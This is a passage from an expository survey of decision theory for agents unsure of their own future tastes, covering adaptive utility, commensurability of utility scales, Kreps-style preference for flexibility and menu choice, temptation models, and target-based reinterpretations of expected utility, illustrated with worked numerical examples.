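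Thinking hard about the sure £3,000 may teach people something about what money means to them. But if their beliefs are well calibrated, what they learn should not change the utility of £3,000 on average. To explain the usual answers, learning would also have to lower that utility below 0.8, and raise it above 0.8 if the experimenter asked the questions in the opposite order. Learning could produce the pattern in some people, but it is a poor explanation for a pattern that does not depend on the order. Target-based models offer a different explanation.

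### Houlding's theorem

Why should an agent average its possible utility functions, instead of, say, acting on the most likely one? Houlding argues from axioms that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. They distinguish roulette lotteries, whose probabilities everybody knows, from horse lotteries, whose prizes depend on events such as the result of a race. The prize in one kind of lottery can be a ticket for the other. They take von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and add two:

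- **Monotonicity.** If two horse lotteries differ only in the prize for one horse, the agent prefers the lottery with the better prize.
- **Reversal.** If a prize depends on both a race and a roulette wheel, the agent does not care which comes first.

An agent that meets all six conditions acts as if it had a probability for each horse and one utility function for the prizes.

Suppose that such an agent also has beliefs P(θ) about its tastes. Houlding's theorem says that adaptive utility is then the only function, up to a choice of origin and unit, with both of these properties:

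1. The agent likes decision d at least as much as decision e exactly when AU(d) ≥ AU(e).
2. The adaptive utility of a mixture, which gives d with probability p and e otherwise, is pAU(d) + (1 − p)AU(e).

The proof uses Anscombe and Aumann's result twice. The first use applies it to each θ separately and yields the functions u(·|θ). Each of these has the second property, and so does any average of them. To get the first property, Houlding treats every decision as a gamble over utility numbers. For the shopper, a banana becomes a 40% chance of a 2 and a 60% chance of a 0. The second use applies the result to preferences over these gambles and yields a utility function for the numbers themselves. If the numbers are already on a common scale, this function can return each number unchanged, and the value of a decision is then its adaptive utility.

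The second use of the result is the weak step. Here "2" stands for a reward paired with a state of mind: eating a banana as someone who likes bananas. The agent must be able to compare this with, for example, eating an apple as someone who dislikes bananas, and with any gamble between the two. Nobody can offer the shopper such a gamble, because it would mean giving her, say, a 70% chance of liking bananas. Houlding accepts this, and replies that the completeness axiom already requires preferences between hypothetical options. But an experimenter could arrange most ordinary hypothetical choices, such as offering a traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery that she has never had to make before.

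The pairs are hard to remove from the theorem. If the "horses" were states of mind and the prizes were plain fruit, a banana would be the better prize on one horse and the worse prize on another. That conflicts with monotonicity, which requires the ranking of prizes to be the same whichever horse wins. Pairing each fruit with a state of mind removes the conflict, but only by assuming that the agent can compare prizes across states of mind. So the theorem shows that an agent with a common scale should average, but not that the agent has such a scale or how to find one.

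Houlding also concedes that if an agent ranked all the pairs directly, adaptive utility would lose much of its point, since the agent would then know its preferences over an even longer list of rewards. One could instead give up completeness and allow a range of utilities for each reward, but then the agent may have no best choice.

Houlding's proof of the theorem also assumes that the agent's tastes are independent of whatever determines the outcome of its decisions, which may not hold. In another of the thesis's examples, a cake shop sells either carrot cake or sponge cake each day, and the owner is good at guessing which one customers will like. Suppose a customer thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, and gets a utility of 1 from the cake she prefers and 0 from the other. A visit would be worth 0.5 if the owner tossed a coin but 1 if he always guessed right, even though the adaptive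 utility of each cake is 0.5 in both cases. When his choice depends on her tastes, she must average over tastes and cakes together.

### Why the units matter

Houlding shows how much depends on the scale with an example that has two decisions and two equally likely states of mind:

| Decision | Utility under θ₁ | Utility under θ₂ | Average | Average with the θ₂ utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
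| d₁ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| d₂ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the original numbers, the agent should choose d₂. Tripling the utilities under θ₂ doesn't change how the agent would rank lotteries if its tastes were θ₂, but the agent should now choose d₁.

The only problem here is how to compare the units of the two utility functions. Adding 10 to both utilities under θ₂ would raise both averages by 5 and leave the choice unchanged, because only the gaps between utilities matter. If the agent's tastes are θ₁, d₂ is better than d₁ by 2 units. If they are θ₂, d₁ is better than d₂ by 1 unit of a different utility function. The decision depends on whether that 1 unit is worth more than 2 units of the first function, and we can't learn this from the choices the agent would make under either θ alone.

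We can infer how an agent weighs the two functions from the choices it makes before it learns its tastes, but only if we know its beliefs. An agent that gives the two states of mind even odds and triples the second function makes the same choices as one that uses the original numbers and thinks θ₂ three times as likely as θ₁. If we know from other evidence that an agent gives the two states even odds, and we see that it is indifferent between d₁ and d₂, we can infer that it counts a unit under θ₂ as two units under θ₁. This could help someone predict the agent's choices, but it doesn't help an agent that is asking how to weigh the two functions. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that choices between menus can reveal which later preferences an agent acts as if it thought possible.

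The problem also arises in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility* (Tesfatsion, 1976), which proposes a method that updates the utilities of policies directly, without updating probabilities. After each period, the agent adds to each policy's score the utility it assigns to what happened, given that policy. The best policy may change if the utilities in different periods are multiplied by different positive numbers, though not if they are all multiplied by the same one. Tesfatsion therefore advises fixing an origin and a unit for utility at the start and keeping to them.

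### Finding a common scale

Possible utility functions are commensurable if we can compare a unit of one with a unit of another. Boutilier (2003) examined when an average of possible utility functions, which he called expected expected utility, gives sensible decisions. He was interested in artificial agents that must act for a user without being sure what the user wants.

Boutilier's condition, extremum equivalence, requires every possible utility function to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. Every function then gives the best outcome the same value, say 1, and the worst outcome the same value, say 0. The traveller met this condition because she was sure that she liked Cardiff most and Amsterdam least. It therefore made sense to average her two possible ratings of Bangkok, 0.9 and 0.6.

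Houlding objects that the condition rules out many cases in which people are unsure of their tastes. If the only rewards are apples and bananas, the shopper's best and worst rewards swap when her preference reverses. The same happens with d₁ and d₂ above. The condition also makes the gap between best and worst equally large under every θ, so an agent can't allow for the possibility that it will turn out not to care much which one it gets.

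Adding outcomes can sometimes help. Suppose the shopper has a favourite food and a least favourite food, and is sure how she feels about both. Houlding suggests describing one state of mind as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food" and another as bananas being as bad as her least favourite. If the favourite food is worth 2, the least favourite 0, and an apple is halfway between them, we get the numbers in the two-lunch example. Any two outcomes with different utilities that don't depend on θ fix the scale, and they need not be the best and worst. But the agent still has to judge that their utilities don't depend on θ, because its choices under each θ can't establish that.

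Houlding's own method allows the best and worst rewards to differ between states of mind. The agent first picks the best and worst of all pairs of reward and state of mind, and assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. Then, for each state of mind θ, it considers a gamble that gives the best pair with probability p and the worst pair otherwise, and finds the p that makes the gamble as good as the best reward under θ. It does the same for the worst reward under θ. These two probabilities fix the scale of u(·|θ).

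One of Houlding's examples is a patient choosing between treatments. Each treatment has a score s for mildness of side effects and a score t for speed of recovery, both from 0 to 1. Under θ₁ the patient cares only about speed, so u = t. Under θ₂ she cares about both equally, so u = 0.5s + 0.5t before scaling. Suppose the best pair is a perfect result under θ₁ and the worst pair is the worst result under θ₁. She then judges that a perfect result under θ₂ is worth 0.7 and the worst result under θ₂ is worth 0.2. The range from 0 to 1 has to shrink to the range from 0.2 to 0.7, so

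u(s, t|θ₂) = 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2 = 0.25s + 0.25t + 0.2

If she thinks the two states of mind are equally likely, her adaptive utility is 0.125s + 0.625t + 0.1. If she had followed Boutilier and scaled both functions to run from 0 to 1, it would have been 0.25s + 0.75t.

The choice of scale can change which treatment she should take. Suppose treatment A has mild side effects and a moderate recovery time (s = 1, t = 0.5), while treatment B has worse side effects but a quicker recovery (s = 0.2, t = 0.7). On Houlding's scale, A scores about 0.54 and B about 0.56, so she should take B. On Boutilier's scale, A scores 0.625 and B 0.575, so she should take A. Her beliefs and her ranking of treatments under each θ are the same in both cases.

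Houlding's method is more general, but it depends on answers like 0.7 and 0.2, which require the patient to compare being cured as a person who cares only about speed with being cured as a person who also minds side effects. No later experience will show whether she got the number right, because she will only ever have one of the two states of mind. Extremum equivalence stipulates the answer instead, which seems reasonable when tastes hardly vary on the best and worst outcomes. When the agent's tastes may reverse, or may become much stronger or weaker, the forecast depends on a judgment that neither method can check against the agent's choices under each θ.

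### Trial aversion

Some people don't like to try new things. Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, use the term trial aversion for a reluctance to choose options whose utility is very uncertain. In the thesis, where θ is a number, Houlding gives an exact definition. An agent is trial averse towards a reward if the utility of the reward at the average value of θ is higher than its adaptive utility:

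u(r|E[θ]) > AU(r)

This holds when u(r|θ) is concave in θ, just as risk aversion corresponds to utility that is concave in money. Houlding also defines a coefficient of trial aversion, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient with derivatives taken with respect to θ.

For example, let θ be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, where 1 means that the shopper prefers apples, 2 that she is indifferent and 3 that she prefers bananas. An apple is worth 1. Houlding considers three ways in which the utility of a banana might depend on θ:

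| Utility of a banana | Adaptive utility | Attitude to trial |
|---|---|---|
| θ − 1 | 1 | neutral |
| e^θ − e² + 1 | 3.7 | seeking |
| ln(θ/2) + 1 | 0.9 | averse |

In every row she is indifferent at the average θ of 2. But if the choice affects only one lunch, she should choose the banana in the second row and the apple in the third.

This definition depends on the numbers for θ, which are often just labels. In the last row, the possible utilities of a banana are about 0.31, 1 and 1.41, with equal probability. If we relabel the states of mind by the logarithm of θ, the utilities, their probabilities and all the shopper's choices stay the same. But the utility of a banana is now a straight-line function of the label, so she counts as trial neutral. Risk aversion doesn't have this problem, because pounds are not arbitrary labels.

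An agent that maximises adaptive utility also doesn't dislike uncertainty about utility as such. It treats an even chance of utility 0 or 2 the same as a certain utility of 1. The shopper in the last row avoids bananas only because the average utility of bananas is less than 1. Trial aversion is a more useful idea when θ measures something with its own units, such as how well a detergent preserves colours. Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's purchase data suggest that buyers avoid unfamiliar detergents for this kind of reason.

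Houlding wonders whether people become more trial averse with age. Older people may well try fewer new things, but the model can explain that without any change in attitude, because they have less time to use what they learn. Similarly, the shopper who thinks there is a 60% chance that she dislikes bananas tries one if she has two lunches left, but not if she has only one.

### When the agent has little idea what to expect

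The model requires the agent to assign a probability to every θ, which is difficult when a reward is completely new. *Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference* (Houlding and Coolen, 2012) suggests a method for cases where prior information is extremely vague. The method uses the agent's experience with other rewards in place of a full set of beliefs about θ.

Houlding's thesis illustrates the idea with fruit. Suppose the shopper knows the utilities of ten fruits on a scale from 0 to 1, and let S be their sum. These utilities divide the scale into eleven intervals, and the method gives the utility of an eleventh fruit a 1/11 chance of falling into each. The method doesn't specify where in the interval the utility lies. The new fruit's expected utility can therefore range from S/11, if the utility is always at the bottom of its interval, to (S + 1)/11, if it is always at the top.

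If the ten known fruits have an average utility of 0.5, the expected utility of the new one is between 5/11 and 6/11, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Houlding and Coolen consider two extreme rules for choosing, one pessimistic and one optimistic. Suppose the shopper is buying a single lunch and her only alternative is a familiar fruit with a utility of 0.5. A pessimist uses the lower figure and chooses the familiar fruit, while an optimist uses the upper one and tries the new fruit. The gap between the two figures is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of fruits she knows, so it is a third for someone who knows only two fruits and shrinks with every new one she tries.

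The method assumes that, as far as the agent can tell, the new fruit is like another draw from the same collection as the old ones. That is plausible for one more fruit on the same stall, but much less so for retirement or parenthood, where a person may have no comparable experiences to count. The method also assumes that the utilities of the known fruits are settled and measured on one scale. An agent who uses it can therefore do without some of the beliefs that adaptive utility requires, but still needs a common scale.

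## What a choice of menu reveals about expected tastes

The shopper in Houlding's example thinks there is a 60% chance that she dislikes bananas, and anyone predicting her lunches has to rely on that estimate. Her choices might give an analyst similar information. If she pays extra to put off choosing tomorrow's lunch until tomorrow, she is presumably unsure what she will want.

Koopmans' axioms for discounting had the agent rank complete programs of consumption. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans 1962, published 1964) instead let the agent choose a set of options and make the final choice later. An agent unsure of its later preferences may want to keep some options open rather than settle on a complete plan. Koopmans concluded that choosing over time might be essentially different from deciding once and for all.

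### Kreps's theorem

A menu, in this literature, is a set of options from which the agent will later pick one. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that like a menu at least as much as any part of it, which is what preference for flexibility means. For menus drawn from a finite list of options, he needed three conditions:

- **Ranking.** The agent can compare any two menus, and its comparisons are transitive.
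- **Flexibility.** Adding options to a menu never makes it worse.
- **Redundancy.** If adding certain options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one does not improve that either.

The last condition makes sense for an agent that cares only about what it will end up picking. If adding chicken to a menu with steak on it doesn't make the menu any better, then the diner foresees no mood in which she would rather have chicken than steak, and adding salad doesn't create such a mood. A diner who enjoys menus with three or more dishes, whatever she ends up picking, violates the condition. She gains nothing from adding chicken to a menu of only steak, but she does gain from adding it to a menu of steak and salad, because it is the third dish.

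Kreps proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks menus by a sum of the form

V(A) = Σ_s π(s)·max U(a, s)

where the maximum is over the options a in menu A. Each s, called a subjective state, stands for one way the agent's tastes might turn out. U(a, s) is the utility of option a if they turn out that way, and π(s) is the weight of the state. (Kreps left out the weights, which amounts to treating the states as equally likely.) The agent acts as if it will learn its tastes and then pick the best option on the menu.

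Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for an evening several months away. She thinks she is equally likely to want steak or salad that night.

| Menu | Utility in a steak mood | Utility in a salad mood | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Salad only | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Steak and salad | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a diner strictly prefers a restaurant that serves two dishes to either of two restaurants that each serve only one of them. If she knew which dish she would want, a menu would be exactly as good as its best dish, and the restaurant with both dishes would tie with one of the others. Her strict preference therefore means she is uncertain about what she will order.

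A preference for flexibility does not prove that an agent is unsure of her tastes, because she might be waiting for news about the world. A walker who knows she dislikes getting wet may still want the option of taking an umbrella until she has seen the forecast. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras et al., 2013) studied this kind of agent using menus of acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. More recently, *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) used menus of acts to study an agent's information costs. An analyst needs some reason to think that no relevant news is coming before interpreting a preference for flexibility as doubt about tastes. An agent with an uncertain target might also pay for extra options if its target could change before it has to choose.

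### Recovering the possible tastes

Kreps's sum fits the agent's choices of menu, but other sums with quite different tastes may fit them just as well. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three options, which we can call steak, salad and pasta. The diner always prefers the longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Two models of her tastes explain this, each with three equally weighted moods:

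| Dish | Model 1: utility in each mood | Model 2: utility in each mood |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Salad | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In model 1 she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes. In model 2 she is never indifferent between any two dishes. Adding up the utility of the best available dish in each mood gives 4, 5 and 6 for menus of one, two and three dishes in model 1, and 3, 5 and 6 in model 2. The ranking of menus is the same in both, so we can't distinguish the models by her choices between ordinary menus.

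Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose one restaurant offers steak, or a coin toss between salad and pasta. A second restaurant offers the same options plus a coin toss between steak and salad. Under model 1, the extra coin toss is useless, because in every mood something else on the menu is at least as good, and both menus are worth 5. Under model 2, the extra coin toss is the best choice in the second mood, where it yields 1.5 and everything else yields 1. The first menu is then worth 4.5 and the second 5, so a diner who would pay for the extra coin toss does not fit model 1.

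Choices between menus of lotteries reveal the full set of an agent's possible tastes, provided that each possible taste obeys the expected-utility axioms. The main condition on the agent is weak. The agent must value a menu the same whether or not it can toss a coin to decide what to pick. If its preferences over menus also satisfy a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, the value it places on a menu is a weighted sum, as in Kreps's formula.

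The proof uses the fact that expected utility makes indifference curves straight. Suppose one model includes a taste that a rival model leaves out. We can construct a menu bounded by one straight indifference line for each taste in either model. Removing the boundary for the disputed taste adds lotteries that raise the best available utility for that taste and no other. The agent should care about this addition if it thinks it might have the disputed taste, and be indifferent otherwise.

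The result also lets us compare two agents. If the first values every added option that the second values, then the first wants flexibility for every taste for which the second does. The agents don't have to be able to name the events that might change their minds. Dekel and colleagues were thinking of people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete, and they left open whether such people foresee the tastes in the model or only act as if they did.

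### Why menus do not reveal the odds

A forecaster also wants to know how likely each taste is, and here the method fails. Take the diner who is choosing between steak and salad, double her utilities in the salad mood, and halve the weight of that mood:

| | Original numbers | Salad-mood utilities doubled, weight halved | The same, with weights adding up to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the steak and salad moods | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
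| Steak only | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Salad only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Steak and salad | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The middle column matches the original numbers because halving the weight cancels the doubled utilities. The last column multiplies every value in the middle column by 4/3, which changes no ranking. So a diner who thinks a salad mood has a 50% chance chooses the same menus as one who gives it a 33% chance but cares twice as much about her dinner when she is in that mood. If the utilities are nine times as large, the chance falls to 10%. Menus of lotteries don't distinguish these diners either, because their ranking is also unchanged.

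In general, for any positive k,

π(s)·max U(a, s) = (π(s)/k)·max [k·U(a, s)]

Menu choices therefore determine only the product of a taste's probability and its intensity. Dekel and colleagues concede in a note that this makes the probabilities "meaningless". The same freedom to rescale utilities could change which decision was best in Houlding's examples, where an agent had to average utility functions without comparable units.

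From choices of menu, the analyst can still learn what the agent would commit to now and which tastes it has in mind, but not how often it will order the salad. A menu with a single dish leaves nothing to decide later, so its value is an average over the possible tastes, like adaptive utility. In every column of the table, steak alone beats salad alone by the same ratio of four to three.

### Adding something whose value is known

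If the diner's moods affect how she feels about food but not about money, money can serve as the common unit. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model of this kind, in which the utility of a meal is the utility of the food, which depends on her mood, plus the utility of money, which doesn't.

Suppose, with the original numbers, that £1 is worth one unit of utility in either mood and the restaurant adds a £1 surcharge to the salad. The diner will still order salad in a salad mood, so the menu's value falls from 3 to 2.5. A 50p charge on everything would be just as bad for her. Since she pays the surcharge only in a salad mood, her probability of being in one is the ratio of 50p to £1, or 50%. With a probability of 33%, the two charges would be equally bad only if £1 were worth twice as much to her in a salad mood as in the other mood, which the assumption about money rules out. That assumption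 is reasonable for one dinner but less so for retirement, where illness could change both what a person enjoys and what she needs money for.

Known events can do the same job. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the menu may depend on an event with a known probability, such as the weather. The event can affect how likely each taste is, but not the utilities that go with it. Suppose hot and cold evenings are equally likely, and the diner can book a different menu for each. An analyst sets some arbitrary scale for the utilities in each mood and infers these weights from her bookings:

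| | Weight of the steak mood | Weight of the salad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Hot evening | 1 | 6 |
| Cold evening | 3 | 2 |

To turn the weights into probabilities, the analyst must multiply the first column by x and the second by y so that each row adds up to one. The equations x + 6y = 1 and 3x + 2y = 1 have one solution, x = 1/4 and y = 1/8. The chance of a salad mood is therefore 3/4 on a hot evening and 1/4 on a cold one. If the weather made no difference to her moods, the two rows would be the same, and the analyst would have only one equation, which is not enough to determine the probabilities.

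The random discounting model instead limits what the agent can be unsure about. The agent knows exactly how much it will like anything it consumes within a period, but doesn't know how patient it will be. It will put weight α on what comes later and 1 − α on the present. Suppose an agent with utility equal to money can receive either 60 next year and 100 the year after, or 100 next year and 50 the year after. It thinks α will be either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. Committing to the first option is worth 80 on average, and committing to the second is worth 75. Keeping both open is worth 86.5, because the agent can take the first if it turns out patient and the second if it doesn't.

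The doubling trick fails here because it would turn weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into 1.4 and 0.6, which no longer add up to one. The agent's choices therefore reveal its probability for each value of α. This works because the model assumes that the agent's attitude to gambles that pay out on one date never changes, just as under ordinary discounting. That assumption rules out, for instance, the possibility that the traveller might stop liking Bangkok.

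### Adding later choices

An analyst could also observe what the agent later picks from the menu. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) combines choices of menu with the frequency of later choices from each menu. If the diner picks steak on two thirds of the evenings when both dishes are available, and her moods explain her choices, a steak mood has probability 2/3. Frequencies alone don't show how much she cares about the dish in each mood, but combining them with her choices of menu does.

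With the original numbers, getting the right dish instead of the wrong one adds 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 to the menu's value through the steak mood and 0.5 × 2 = 1 through the salad mood. Her menu choices fix the ratio between these contributions. Dividing each contribution by the observed frequency of its mood gives utility gaps between the right and wrong dish of 2.25 for steak and 3 for salad. So getting the right dish matters more to her in a salad mood, although the steak mood had the larger gap in the original numbers.

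Ahn and Sarver use two conditions to link the data sets. If adding a dish makes a menu better, the diner must sometimes choose that dish. If she sometimes chooses an added dish, it must make the menu better, unless she was breaking a tie. To exclude ties, they apply the second condition only to dishes she would still sometimes choose after every small change to the dish or to the rest of the menu. When both conditions hold, one set of tastes and probabilities explains all her choices, and the probabilities are unique.

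A mismatch between how a diner values a menu and what she later orders can also be informative. If she sees no point in having salad on the menu but then sometimes orders it, she has failed to foresee one of her tastes. If she pays to have dishes available and never orders them, she may value freedom of choice for its own sake.

But the two conditions check only which tastes the diner foresees, not how likely she thinks they are. Suppose she thinks both moods are equally likely, but she ends up wanting steak on two thirds of evenings. She still meets both conditions. Ahn and Sarver's method takes the observed frequencies as her beliefs and adjusts the utilities to fit, so it interprets her bad forecast as strong feelings about salad. Ahn and Sarver defend using observed choices as a benchmark, and this is a sensible convention if people forecast well, but it can't be used to test whether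 they do.

Frequencies can also mislead if people pick their restaurant after they know what they are in the mood for. Suppose half of all diners want steak, and all of them go to a restaurant that serves both steak and salad. Of those who want salad, half go there and the rest go to a salad bar. Two thirds of the orders at the restaurant will then be for steak, although only half of all diners wanted it. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) addresses this problem by using data on both the menus people face and the choices they make. It sets up a transport problem in which the analyst may match people with a given taste to an observed menu and choice only if they would make that choice from that menu. This yields bounds on how common each taste is. Under a further assumption about how people come to face their menus, the analyst can also calculate exactly how often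 people would choose each option if their tastes did not influence which menu they faced.

For a one-off choice far in the future, there may be no frequencies to observe. Someone choosing a pension plan at thirty will retire once, and their choices then will come too late to inform the forecast.

### Choices over many periods

Dynamic models use choices between menus that lead to later menus. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, let the agent's beliefs about its tastes change over time, and showed that its choices reveal both how those beliefs evolve and its discount factor. Ahn and Sarver explain that an earlier version of this work used the value of what comes next to identify the beliefs for each period. A better menu tomorrow thus plays much the same role as money did for the diner. In principle, this gives a forecaster a probability for each taste at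 each date, which the static theory lacked, but these are the agent's own probabilities and may be wrong. The forecaster would also need to know how the agent ranks some very elaborate plans.

The theory has implications for markets, where data are easier to get. If changes in taste cause some of the volatility in asset prices, investors should be willing to pay more for assets they can sell easily. *Preferences with Taste Shock Representations* (2016) therefore predicts that price volatility and the liquidity premium will rise and fall together.

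We can also find out which tastes the agent thinks possible by using sequences of goods over time instead of lotteries. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, consider an agent whose ranking of goods stays the same once the agent has learned it. Suppose the diner will choose a whole sequence of dinners from a menu. Every sequence gives her steak or salad on the first night, steak or pasta on the second, salad or pasta on the third, and the same dish from then on. "Steak, steak, pasta" is the best of these sequences only if she likes steak most and salad least. If the menu already has the best sequence for every other possible ranking, she will pay to add this one only if she thinks she might have that ranking.

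In the full model, the agent learns how it ranks two goods by consuming both, after which the ranking is fixed. This suggests a way to distinguish learning from changing tastes. A diner who has never tried steak or salad may want both on the menu because she expects to find out which she prefers. If she has eaten both for years and still wants both on the menu, learning of this kind can't be the reason, and she probably expects her tastes to vary.

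Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) point out in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* that what a consumer learns about her tastes may depend on someone else's choices. In their model, a firm decides which goods she tries together. If she has only ever had two goods as a bundle, she can't tell which one caused a pleasant surprise. She learns the most when the firm offers goods one at a time, but a firm that knows her mistakes can design bundles that keep her from correcting them. Her later estimates of her tastes may therefore depend on the firm's interests, even though her true tastes are fixed.

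In most of these models, choices reveal an agent's tastes or help it learn them, but don't change them. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) develops a continuous-time theory in which preferences evolve endogenously. In the usual dynamic models of random choice, an agent that chose steak yesterday is more likely to choose it today only because yesterday's choice was a sign of a lasting taste. The paper proves that no such model can produce the feedback it studies. The difference matters for prediction because giving people steak could change their later tastes only if preferences evolve endogenously. Fudenberg and Strzalecki also found that models of random choice that are identical for a single decision can be distinguished using data on several decisions, because they differ in how the agent regards its own later choices.

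### When agents prefer smaller menus

Kreps assumed that extra options never hurt, but a dieter may prefer a café that sells only fruit to one that also sells crisps. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain such choices by temptation. In their model, the agent has a utility function u for what it wants now and another, v, for what will tempt it later, and a menu is worth

V(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(a)

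The first maximum determines what the agent will pick, and the second is the pull of the most tempting option. Let fruit have u = 5 and v = 0, and crisps u = 2 and v = 2. The fruit-only menu is worth 5. With crisps available, the dieter still picks fruit, because u + v is 5 for fruit and 4 for crisps, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3 because resisting takes effort. If v for crisps is 4, their u + v rises to 6, so she gives in and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2.

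In the first of these cases, the dieter would pay to remove an option she would never have taken. Ahn and Sarver exclude this by assuming that two menus are equally good if they lead to the same choices. An analyst who saw only what she ate would miss the temptation.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a combined menu always ranks between its two parts. Dekel and colleagues doubt this. They imagine a person who might crave something sweet or something salty. One menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and the other has the same healthy snack and a salty one. The combined menu may be worse than either, because it exposes her to both cravings. Their theory allows for any number of such tastes by letting some weights in the sum be negative. When the menus contain lotteries, the agent's choices determine the sign of each weight, so an analyst can tell which tastes the agent wants to satisfy and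 which it wants to guard against. Two models that fit the same choices can differ even in these signs if the menus contain only plain options.

On this reading, a wish for a smaller menu is as much a forecast of later tastes as a wish for a larger one. The dieter expects to want crisps, and Ulysses expected to want to stay with the sirens. But people can also want fewer options without expecting their tastes to change. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a physician who worries about how her decisions will look in hindsight. She can offer an established treatment and a standard one, or add an experimental treatment:

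| Treatment | Utility for a type 1 patient | Utility for a type 2 patient |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

The two types are equally common, and after a test she will put the chance of type 1 at either 60% or 40%. If the experimental treatment is available, she will use it when the chance is 60% and use the standard treatment when it is 40%, for an average utility of 6.5. Without the experimental treatment, the average is 6. But once the patient's type is known, people will compare her choice with the best treatment on her menu for that type. Her choices fall short of the best by an average of 3.5 with the experimental treatment available and 2 without it. If each unit of shortfall lowers her utility by K, the larger menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K and the smaller one 6 − 2K. She therefore prefers the smaller menu when K is above 1/3, even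 though she faces no temptation and her tastes don't change.

Cheung and Wang's main axiom helps to separate this kind of hindsight scrutiny from temptation as a motive for restricting a menu. In their model, adding an option never makes a menu worse if, in every state of the world, something already on the menu gives a result at least as good. Crisps are such an option for the dieter, because she currently ranks the fruit higher in every state. If she would still pay to keep crisps off the menu, hindsight scrutiny of this kind can't be the reason.

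She might instead fear regret. Cheung and Wang contrast their agent with the one in Todd Sarver's model, where even an option that looks inferior beforehand can make a menu worse, because the agent may later wish it had chosen that option. A preference for more options may also have another explanation. Pennesi notes that people may like a larger menu because they look forward to the pleasure of having chosen better than the alternatives, and that preferring the larger menu shows only that this expected pleasure outweighs the fear of regret.

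## Axioms for an uncertain target in place of a utility function

A homeowner who has decided to accept any offer of $15,000 or more doesn't need a utility function, because she can judge each offer as acceptable or not and take the first acceptable one. Simon used this example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he argued that nobody had shown that people do the calculations expected utility requires. In his alternative, satisficing, an agent sets an aspiration level and searches until it finds an option that meets that level.

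One objection is that a seller who would be satisfied with $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that sellers often have to accept or refuse each offer before they see the next. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of later research and concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do very well when it doesn't.

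### From aspiration levels to uncertain targets

Target-based models keep the aspiration level but drop the rule of stopping at the first option that meets it. The agent compares all its options and picks the one most likely to reach its target. This rule is crude if the agent knows its target exactly. Someone who knows she needs £100 would be indifferent between £99 and nothing, and between £100 and £1 million. But if she thinks the amount she needs could be anything from £0 to £200, every extra pound up to £200 improves her chances of having enough.

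The idea has roots in insurance, where a company that runs out of capital has to close. In *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game*, Borch (1966) studied the dividends such a firm should pay. Two years later he pointed out that ranking risky prospects by the firm's chance of survival is equivalent to ranking them by expected utility (cited in Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti, 2015, *A Target-Oriented Approach*).

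Berhold (1973), in *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions*, came to the same equivalence from the other side. A utility function that increases between a lower and an upper bound has the properties of a cumulative distribution function, and he used this to calculate certainty equivalents. In one of his cases, both the utility function and the gamble are normal. We can work it out by treating the utility function as the distribution of a target T with mean m and variance v. Let the gamble X have mean μ and variance s². It meets the target when X − T is at least zero, and this difference is normal with mean μ − m and variance v + s². A sure amount c has the same chance of meeting the target when

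(c − m)/√v = (μ − m)/√(v + s²)

Suppose the target has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the gamble has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 40. Then c is 100 + 30 × 40/50 = 124, which is below the gamble's mean, so the agent is risk-averse. If the gamble's mean is 60 instead, c is 76, which is above the mean, so the agent seeks risk.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that we can describe anyone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Their result covers lotteries with known probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to choices in which the agent has to judge the probabilities itself.

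### Reading utility as a probability

Bordley and LiCalzi start from axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered acts, whose outcomes depend on which state of the world turns out to be the actual one. An agent that meets his axioms behaves as if it had a probability for every event and a utility function for outcomes, and chose the act with the highest expected utility. With a finite list of outcomes, the argument from there to a target has four steps:

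1. The axioms determine the utility function U up to its origin and unit. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which uses up that freedom.
2. U now runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as outcomes get better, so it has the properties of a cumulative distribution function.
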